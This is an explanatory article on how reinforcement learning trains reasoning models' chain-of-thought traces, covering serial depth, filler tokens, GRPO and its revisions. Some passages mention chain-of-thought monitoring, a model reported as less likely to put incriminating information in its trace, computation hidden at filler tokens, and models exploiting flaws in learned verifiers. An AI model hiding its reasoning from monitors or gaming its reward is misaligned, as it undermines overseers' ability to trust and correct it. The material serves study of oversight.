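# Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning on natural-language reasoning traces

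## What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a text, often a long one, before it answers. This text is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call a "chain of thought" (CoT). In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, works through an approach, checks the result and starts again if the check fails, using ordinary language mixed with formulas or code. Developers make these models mainly by rewarding attempts that end in a good answer and by training on examples of written reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits written traces with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the preceding two years.

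### From tokens to a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes them one at a time.

Each new token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to prediction. Software first turns every token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers that combine information from different places in the text, and the output of the last layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Nearly all of the probability should fall on "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but it will spread over several words after "my favourite colour is". The software then samples one token, which means drawing it at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how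 random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. Above zero, the same question can lead to different texts. Reinforcement learning depends on that variety because it works by comparing better attempts with worse ones.

Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, which is why a trace can help. One forward pass can carry out only so many steps of computation in a row, a limit Hashim calls "depth". If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it.

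Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gave a small example in September 2026. The task is to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. A trace along the lines of that example might read:

> I need two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. I'll try 5 and 5. Their sum is 10, but their product is 25, so this pair fails. I'll try 3 and 7. Their sum is 10 and their product is 21, so this pair works.

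The answer that follows is simply "3 and 7".

Consider the point in the first attempt just after "The product is". The input at that moment consists of the question and every word of the trace up to there, and the likeliest next token is "25". Once "25" stands in the text, later passes no longer have to multiply 5 by 5. They only have to compare 25 with 21, and after the words "so this pair fails" a new attempt is a much likelier continuation than a final answer. Researchers call this return to an earlier choice backtracking. No separate module checks the work or keeps a list of failed pairs, since the text does both jobs. (The software does store the vectors it has computed for earlier tokens, to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text.)

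A current model could probably solve this puzzle without writing a trace, but hard problems need far more text. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Willison (2024) reported in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the company suggested developers allow around 25,000 tokens for the trace on suitable prompts.

### The terms of training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no strong tendency to answer questions, let alone work through them. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the base model into an assistant, a coding agent or a reasoning model.

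Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), and its terms come from the study of agents that act in an environment. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. For a language model the action is writing the next token, and the policy, usually written π, is the model itself. Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability that it replies to a prompt x with a whole text y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is a product:

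π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a task, with its trace, any actions and its answer. A reward is a number that scores the rollout, and training changes the weights so that rollouts with a high reward become more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. For the number puzzle, a short program could award 1 for the pair 3 and 7 and 0 for anything else. Trying 5 and 5 along the way would not lower the reward.

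Rollouts become longer and more varied when a model operates a computer. In the training loop Raschka describes, the model receives a task and a screenshot and writes a command, such as a mouse click or a key press. Other software executes the command and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or fails. The reward depends on whether the task succeeded, just as it depends on finding the right pair of numbers in the puzzle.

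### A short history

Researchers had language models write out intermediate steps some years before the term "reasoning model" came into use. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the space for these steps a scratchpad. For the sum 29 + 57, their training text showed the long addition digit by digit, including the carried 1, before the answer, 86. They trained models of up to a billion weights on sums of up to eight digits. Even the largest failed without a scratchpad, but models above a certain size solved the task with one. Larger models with a scratchpad also did better on nine- and ten-digit sums, which were not in the training data. The method needed enough data to work. When trained on only 374 Python problems, a model that wrote out each program's execution step by step predicted the right output 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that predicted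 it directly.

Weeks later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got existing models to write out intermediate steps without any training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and then asked a new question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, worked examples more than doubled the scores of OpenAI's largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did without them. Willison recounts that a simpler version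 followed in May 2022, which just told the model to think "step by step".

None of this work rewarded a model for steps that led to a right answer. OpenAI was pursuing that idea by 2023. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project named RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He gives no figures, so the date rests on his memory.

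OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported its results on the AIME, a contest for the strongest American high-school mathematics students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and it also rose with the amount of computation spent on each question. The announcement did not describe the algorithm. OpenAI also hid the raw traces and showed users a summary. Willison, a developer, objected to paying for tokens that customers could not read. OpenAI's stated reasons in 2024 included improving user experience, keeping a competitive advantage and being able to monitor traces that had not been trained to look acceptable. Pachocki now ranks monitoring first and preventing competitors from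 copying second.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method along with its models, so outsiders could study how a reasoning model is trained instead of guessing from a company's announcement. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned from rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format, with no written reasoning to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, roughly matching o1's score from a few months earlier.

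The basic approach remains in use. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and can write a long chain of thought before they respond. Raschka expects the same of practically any large language model in the foreseeable future, including Astra, even if it runs the same layers several times per token, as the press has reported. In November, OpenAI's researchers were still studying written traces as a means of oversight in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

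### Prompting, imitation and reward

People use "chain-of-thought reasoning" to describe text produced by at least three procedures. The texts can look alike, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one procedure to another.

Prompting a model to write out its reasoning does not change its weights. The worked examples or the instruction change only the input, and their effect ends when they are removed. Prompting therefore depends on what the model learned in earlier training, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that small models gained nothing from it.

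Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does change the weights. The developer supplies a complete text, with problem, reasoning and answer, and training raises the probability of each successive token in it. A model trained on the number-puzzle trace above also learns to write the failed attempt with 5 and 5, because the attempt is part of the example. Training does not take into account whether the model's own attempts would succeed. The scratchpad models learned this way. Good written reasoning is expensive to produce in quantity, as Wei and colleagues pointed out. *DeepSeek-R1* adds the stronger objection that a model that copies human reasoning can get no better than its examples and will not find ways of reasoning that people do not use. For this reason, DeepSeek started R1-Zero without any such examples. The objection is a hypothesis, and R1-Zero's scores alone do not prove it.

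With an outcome reward, the developer needs to supply only problems and a way to check the answers, not any reasoning. The model writes several rollouts for the same problem (DeepSeek used 16), and training makes those that reach the right answer more probable, along with the wording that led to it. Nobody checks that wording, so it may be a valid derivation or contain two errors that cancel out. Earlier models that were prompted to reason also sometimes reached right answers through wrong reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a Google model had answered correctly and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence, though an outcome reward would have scored all 50 the same.

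In practice, developers combine the methods. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common recipe: supervised fine-tuning on long traces as a "cold start", followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a program or an answer key determines the reward. A finished model's trace therefore reflects the examples it imitated, the rewards it received, and the user's prompt. To attribute a feature of the trace to reinforcement learning, a researcher has to compare the model before and after that stage, or train a model with only one of the two stages.

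### What depends on the use of text

Reasoning models write out their intermediate results as text. This is a design choice, since a network could pass those results along as vectors without turning them into words. It raises the question of which problems a model can solve only with a written trace. Another question is whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining.

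The trace may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the factors and steps that actually produced the answer. In the number puzzle, a capable model might settle on 3 and 7 within a single forward pass and still write what looks like a search, including the detour through 5 and 5, because its training texts were full of such detours. Raschka notes that nothing guarantees a complete and faithful account, and in 2024 OpenAI made its hopes for monitoring conditional on the trace being "faithful and legible".

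Another issue is transparency, or how far people can use the text to oversee the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research organisations, described human-language reasoning as a "unique opportunity" to catch an intent to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information into its trace. How much can an overseer still learn from the text, and which training decisions preserve or destroy that?

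## Why models reason in text

The case for reasoning in text has four premises. Writing tokens lets a model carry out more steps of computation in a row. Pretraining on human writing makes useful reasoning fairly likely before reinforcement learning begins. Developers have efficient ways to train a model on sequences of tokens. People and software can also use text outside the model. Some of these premises would also hold if the trace were in a private code, so they explain why a model writes something before it answers but not why people can read what it writes.

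### Serial depth

Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, each hiding a different coin, then lists a thousand swaps of two cups and asks where each coin ends up. Most people would write down the arrangement after every swap. A model can do the same in its trace, so that each new line depends only on the previous line and one more swap. A model that answers immediately has to work out the whole result in one forward pass.

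The difficulty comes from how information moves through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Within one pass through the network, information moves up from layer to layer, and each layer can also read what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Information cannot move back down within a pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that it can get from a late layer to an early one only through a token that the model writes and then reads.

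A network with 100 layers that answers immediately can run at most 100 layer steps in sequence between the question and the answer. A longer prompt does not change this, because the network processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. Reading 1,000 tokens takes 100,000 layer computations, but the longest chain of dependent steps is still 100. If the model instead writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, each token takes a new run through the 100 layers, and each run can depend on the token before it. The chain can then reach 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 dependent steps. That is an upper limit, and a token such as "the" probably adds very little to the computation.

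A layer is a loose unit because designers can divide the same operations into layers in different ways. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count successive elementary operations instead. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three rounds of adding in pairs. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, it is at most 11,662, even with the longest input the model accepts. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a similar count and found no open-source reasoning model above 17,000. The figure has grown slowly over the years, and developers have obtained longer computations mainly by having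 models write more.

Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, makes the argument precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1). Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this limit changes with the length of the trace.

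| Trace length for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 tokens | Only problems in L, the class that needs memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 tokens | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, such as tracking the cups; nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
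| Polynomial in n | for n², a million tokens | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A very short trace adds little to what a transformer can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta's 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, gives a tighter upper bound of TC⁰ for transformers with traces of logarithmic length.

To show what longer traces can do, Merrill and Sabharwal gave a proof in which a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes symbols. The transformer writes one token per machine step, recording what the machine did. To take the next step, it adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, then retrieves the symbol last written there. The proof does not require the trace to resemble an explanation.

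Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, came closer to ordinary mathematics by studying arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime. Assuming that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to log n, a transformer of fixed depth cannot answer these problems directly for every input length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length. With steps written in the notation people use, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. They also trained small transformers on these tasks and on two standard programming problems. Models that learned the steps solved the tasks, including inputs longer than any in training, while models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

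Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Without a trace, such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, which lacks majority gates and is provably smaller than TC⁰. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. As a control, their experiments included addition that wraps around, which is easy to do in parallel, and shallow networks learned it without a trace. Combining permutations, which is the cup problem, needed either a trace or a much deeper network.

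The claim that a trace adds power rests on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a layer reads other positions. The theorems are about inputs of unlimited length and the best possible weights, so a developer cannot use them to tell which problems of practical size a particular model needs a trace for, or whether training will find the right weights. For example, a network could combine the thousand swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds, which 100 layers might well accommodate.

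Even if the argument is fully correct, a model needs only some channel from late layers back to early ones, and that channel doesn't have to be text. Networks that loop over their layers can also provide serial depth, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes.

### The pretraining prior

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. Suppose each rollout has a 5% chance of success and the developer samples 16 per problem, as DeepSeek did. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. If the chance per rollout is one in a million, that figure drops to about 16 in a million, and training has almost nothing to reward. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce any particular ten-token sentence only once in 10⁵⁰ tries.

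Pretraining makes a model reasonably likely to write out reasoning, because the training text includes many worked solutions, proofs and arguments. Researchers call this starting distribution a prior. DeepSeek's R1-Zero already solved 15.6% of its AIME problems when reinforcement learning began, so there were successes to reinforce. Instructing a model to think step by step also works without examples, which suggests that the model already has a tendency to reason this way.

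The prior is also the main reason to expect readable traces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model to use words as people use them, because this helps it predict human text. Training for correct answers adds a separate incentive to make the trace useful, whether or not people can follow it. They judged that pretraining still shaped traces more than reasoning training did in early 2026, but warned that this could change if developers scaled up reasoning training significantly. Sheffield and colleagues add that reinforcement learning searches mainly among texts derived from the pretraining distribution, so it is more likely to find an improvement close to ordinary language than a new code far from it.

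*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a trace is constrained imitation of reasoning patterns from the pretraining data rather than abstract reasoning. If this is true, models should generalise weakly and fluently copy bad arguments. The paper may be right about many traces, but imitated steps can still help a model compute an answer. The small transformers that Feng and colleagues trained learned their steps by imitation, then solved longer problems than they had seen. If the paper is right, the readability of traces depends even more heavily on human writing.

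Either way, the prior describes where training starts. It does not hold the trace in place afterwards.

### Training on tokens

Models can learn efficiently from written examples because the whole text exists in advance. The network can predict every token of a 1,000-token solution in a single pass, with each position blocked from seeing later tokens, so it gets 1,000 training signals at once. Generating a solution is much slower because the model has to finish each token before it starts the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, identify this loss of parallelism as the drawback of a trace. If the intermediate steps were vectors, developers would have no human-written examples of them to train on.

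Text also suits reinforcement learning because a trace has an explicit probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities, which training can raise or lower according to the reward. Methods that do this, called policy gradients, avoid a limitation of backpropagation, the usual way to train a network. Backpropagation works out how a small change early in a computation would alter the result, but it cannot follow a change through the sampling of tokens, because tokens are discrete.

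Passing a vector straight back into the network, instead of sampling a token, would let backpropagation adjust each intermediate step in detail, which may be a richer signal than one reward for a whole rollout. Sheffield and colleagues see a danger in this method because small adjustments that suit the next layer need not correspond to anything a person would understand. A policy gradient, by contrast, changes the probability of texts the model has written.

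Still, the argument from probabilities applies to any fixed set of symbols. Abstract chain of thought, a method that Sheffield and colleagues discuss, adds tokens to the vocabulary that have no meaning from pretraining, and the model assigns them probabilities as it does any other token. Human language has a clear advantage only in imitation, because the existing examples are in human language.

### Uses outside the model

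A coding agent illustrates most of the practical advantages of text. When its context fills up, it can replace the early part with a written summary. It can save notes to a file and read them the next day, or send a message to another agent. It can pass a program to a compiler and read the error message. A developer can correct one wrong line in the agent's reasoning trace and train on the corrected version. Another model can learn from the same text even if it has a different number of layers, while a hidden vector is generally usable only by the network that produced it.

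Reasoning in text also helps researchers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes traces as "pre-interpreted" because they are already sentences and need no decoding, and suggests that in the best case they could serve as a log of a system's thoughts. Developers have also found faults in their own tests by reading traces, such as broken tools and answers the model had memorised.

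Most of these uses need readable text only at certain points. A compiler needs valid code and a colleague needs an intelligible note, but neither needs the thousands of tokens that came before. The practical advantages give developers a good reason to want readable traces, but ordinary training for correct answers does not ensure them, because an outcome reward does not score readability. Readable traces also have a drawback, because English is, in Hashim's words, "not particularly efficient".

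### How little a token carries

Text is inefficient because a token can hold far less information than a hidden vector. Choosing one of N equally likely items conveys log₂ N bits. One network that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token carries at most 17.2 bits. Its hidden vectors contain 2,048 numbers each. If the network stores each number in 16 bits, one vector holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much as a token. A trace of 1,000 tokens could hold roughly half as much as a single vector.

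In ordinary prose, each token actually conveys even less information. A token to which the model assigned probability one half conveys one bit, and many tokens in a sentence are more predictable than that.

But the comparison overstates the loss in two ways. First, the 32,768 bits are raw storage, and a network may use only a small part of them for anything that matters later. Second, the narrow channel restricts only information passing from the last layer back to the first. Within a layer, later tokens can still read the stored vectors of earlier ones at full width. The narrow channel is wide enough for many problems, where the next step needs only a number, a line of algebra or the order of five cups. Text probably loses more when the intermediate result is something like a spatial layout or a long list of candidates with different degrees of confidence.

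The bandwidth argument gives developers an ongoing reason to look for alternatives to text, but it doesn't show that current models reason badly in text.

### Dots in place of words

If extra tokens help because they allow more computation, it might not matter what they are. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with rows of dots, which they call filler tokens. They trained a small four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the task is to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, models that answered immediately reached 66% accuracy, which was close to guessing. Models that had a row of dots before the answer reached 100% after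 a fifth as many training steps. On a second puzzle, repeating the input with dots in between raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% achieved with written steps.

In 3SUM, the dots give the network extra space to compute. It can add up a different pair of strings at each dot, and the next layer can check all the sums against the list at once. The model did not choose the dots, so none of them depends on the content of an earlier one.

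Pfau and colleagues also found that models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Models that trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy. They also needed to see written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, did not teach the models to use dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

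Newer models gain from filler tokens without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without a reasoning trace, and filler raised its score from 45% to 51%. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains in two open models on small systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, filler raised its score only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question had no effect.

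Brauer and colleagues have evidence that the stored vectors at the filler dots hold part of the solution, so the filler does more than draw out a better answer by making the prompt look like a test. When they put the vectors from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from around 236th to 15th among the model's candidates, although the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. With an automated method that used no labelled examples, they could also read the intermediate values out of these vectors 82–94% of the time, on tasks chosen for their clear intermediate steps.

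Filler tokens do not replace a long written trace. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens solves exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that similar results hold when the type of attention or the width of the network changes. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps than one forward pass does. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in an immediate answer, but spread over more positions. With a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

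Filler weakens the inference that a trace shows all the computation behind an answer. A model that writes a hundred sensible words before answering may be using those positions to compute something the words don't mention, provided the computation can run in parallel.

### What would survive a private code

A developer could take a finished reasoning model and rearrange its input and output tables according to a secret list that pairs every token with another, so that "sum" comes out as "lantern". The model would then print nonsense, but its computation would be the same. The chain of dependent steps would be as long as before, each relabelled trace would be as probable as the original, and the answers would be as good. The serial-depth theorems and the policy gradient apply equally to both models, so they give reasons for more computation and for a trace made of discrete symbols, but not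 for writing the trace in English.

The practical advantages would mostly disappear, at least for anyone without the list. Models don't start out like this one because of the pretraining prior. Reinforcement learning begins with words that already have their human meanings and would have to move away from them. Written examples also reinforce those meanings, as long as they come from people or from models that write like people. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* similarly argues that a hard enough task forces a transformer to put information it needs into the trace, but it bases the expectation that people can understand the trace on the prior, not on the transformer's design. The case for readable text therefore depends on how strongly the prior persists through later training and on whether developers choose to protect it.

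## How reinforcement learning trains the reasoning trace

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats one short procedure thousands of times. The model starts out writing as it learned to in pretraining, and the repeated procedure determines how that writing develops.

### One training step

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-documented large example. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of the R1 paper, gives the training settings. At each training step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all, at a sampling temperature of 1. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in training up to 65,536.

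The model was prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then scored each rollout. It compared the final answer with an answer key for mathematics problems and ran the code on test cases for programming problems. This accuracy reward had the same weight as a format reward, which the model earned by using the reasoning tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

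The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer checkers, compilers and proof checkers symbolic verifiers, and distinguishes them from learned verifiers, which are neural networks. DeepSeek relied on symbolic verifiers for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit the flaws of a neural verifier when training runs long enough.

The software then uses the 512 scores to update the model's weights. It compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same question and assigns the rollout an advantage, which is positive if it did better than average and negative if it did worse. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the better rollouts become more probable in their contexts and those of the worse ones less probable. The updated model writes the next batch. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

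### The objective and its gradient

Training tries to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt from the training set, y for the model's complete rollout in reply, and R for the reward. E means the average over prompts and rollouts. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the share of attempts that succeed.

The policy gradient improves J by changing how probable each text is. J is a sum, over all possible rollouts, of probability times reward. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest, and for any probability π it is true that ∇π = π × ∇ log π. It follows that

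∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where π_θ is the model with weights θ. The probability of a rollout is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

∇ log π_θ(y | x) = Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum is the weight change that would make one token more probable at its position. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same terms, but on text that someone else supplied. With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy gradient amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own successful rollouts. Similarly, STaR, a method from 2022, had a model write out reasoning and then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to right answers.

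In this form, the model learns nothing directly from its failures, and the estimate from a handful of rollouts is very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward R, and the difference R − b is called the advantage. A sensible choice for b is the model's average reward on the prompt. A failed rollout then has a negative weight, so its tokens become less probable, and a well-chosen baseline also makes the estimate less noisy. The average gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1, which makes the terms introduced by b cancel out.

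### GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers had long used for language models, gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial text. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the reward is also hard when traces are long. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* points out that a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so the first half of a trace is a poor predictor of the result.

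*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. For G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model attempts the puzzle from the first section four times (find two numbers with sum 10 and product 21), and only the first rollout gives 3 and 7. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

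Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the successful trace began by trying 5 and 5, training reinforces the words of that failed attempt as strongly as the words that led to 3 and 7. It does the same for a mistake such as "5 times 5 is 20" that the model corrected two lines later. If a failed rollout has nine sound steps and one bad one, training makes all ten less likely.

If a token makes no difference to the chance of success, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out over many groups. A token that helps becomes more likely overall. Training can still reinforce a detour that usually precedes a correction, because the correction earns the reward. But averaging takes many rollouts, and a group average is a rough baseline when the group is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples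 per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with others for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In the earlier example of 16 rollouts with a 5% chance of success each, all the rollouts fail in 44% of groups, and at a 95% chance they all succeed equally often. At 50%, the rollouts almost never all have the same result, so the useful training problems are those that the model solves some of the time.

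The full objective adds two restraints. To keep rollouts apart from tokens, let oᵢ be the i-th rollout, |oᵢ| its length in tokens, oᵢₜ its t-th token and oᵢ,<ₜ everything before that token. GRPO maximises

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ]

with ρᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ | x, oᵢ,<ₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ | x, oᵢ,<ₜ)

The ratio ρ is needed because the model changes while it is still learning from rollouts it wrote earlier. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the weights after each batch. From the second batch on, the current model π_θ therefore differed from the model π_old that wrote the rollouts. A ratio of 1.5 means that a token is 50% more probable under π_θ than under π_old.

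The clip function limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With a typical ε of 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, so these rollouts no longer push the token's probability up. With a negative advantage, the downward push stops at 0.8. This limits how much a few lucky rollouts can change the model at once. The value of ε varies widely in practice. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set it to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as probable before the upper limit applies, on the grounds that low values discard the gradients of too many tokens.

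The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, a frozen earlier copy. D estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For each token, D = q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. D is zero if the two probabilities are equal. If the current model gives a token twice the reference probability, q is 0.5 and D is about 0.19.

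GRPO specifies how rewards become updates but not where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to score the rollouts, and its 7-billion-weight model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but almost as well after tuning, so GRPO does not clearly learn better. Its main advantage is that developers can skip the tuning and the second network.

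### Corrections to GRPO

Two influential revisions of GRPO appeared within days of each other in March 2025. One was *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They first tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reported score of 47% on the 2024 AIME, starting from the same open base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but plain GRPO reached only 30%. They then fixed a series of faults one by one.

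| Change, in the order they added it | Fault it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30% |
| Ignore rollouts that hit the length limit | Sound reasoning counted as a failure because it was cut short | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | Rare tokens could hardly gain probability, and rollouts became nearly identical | 38% |
| Penalise length gradually as the limit approaches | Models had no graded signal to finish in time | 41% |
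| Weight all tokens in the batch equally | Tokens in long rollouts counted for less than tokens in short ones | 42% |
| Replace prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail | Groups without a signal left fewer useful prompts in each batch | 50% |

With ε at 0.2, clipping lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. This fault makes it easier for training to reinforce choices the model already favors than to make unlikely ones more common. Each score in the table includes the effects of all earlier changes, and adding them in a different order might have divided the gains differently, so the table doesn't rank the changes. The finished system needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

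The other revision, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), concerns the two divisions in the formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that each one biases the result. Dividing by |oᵢ| spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, and the model drifts towards them. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

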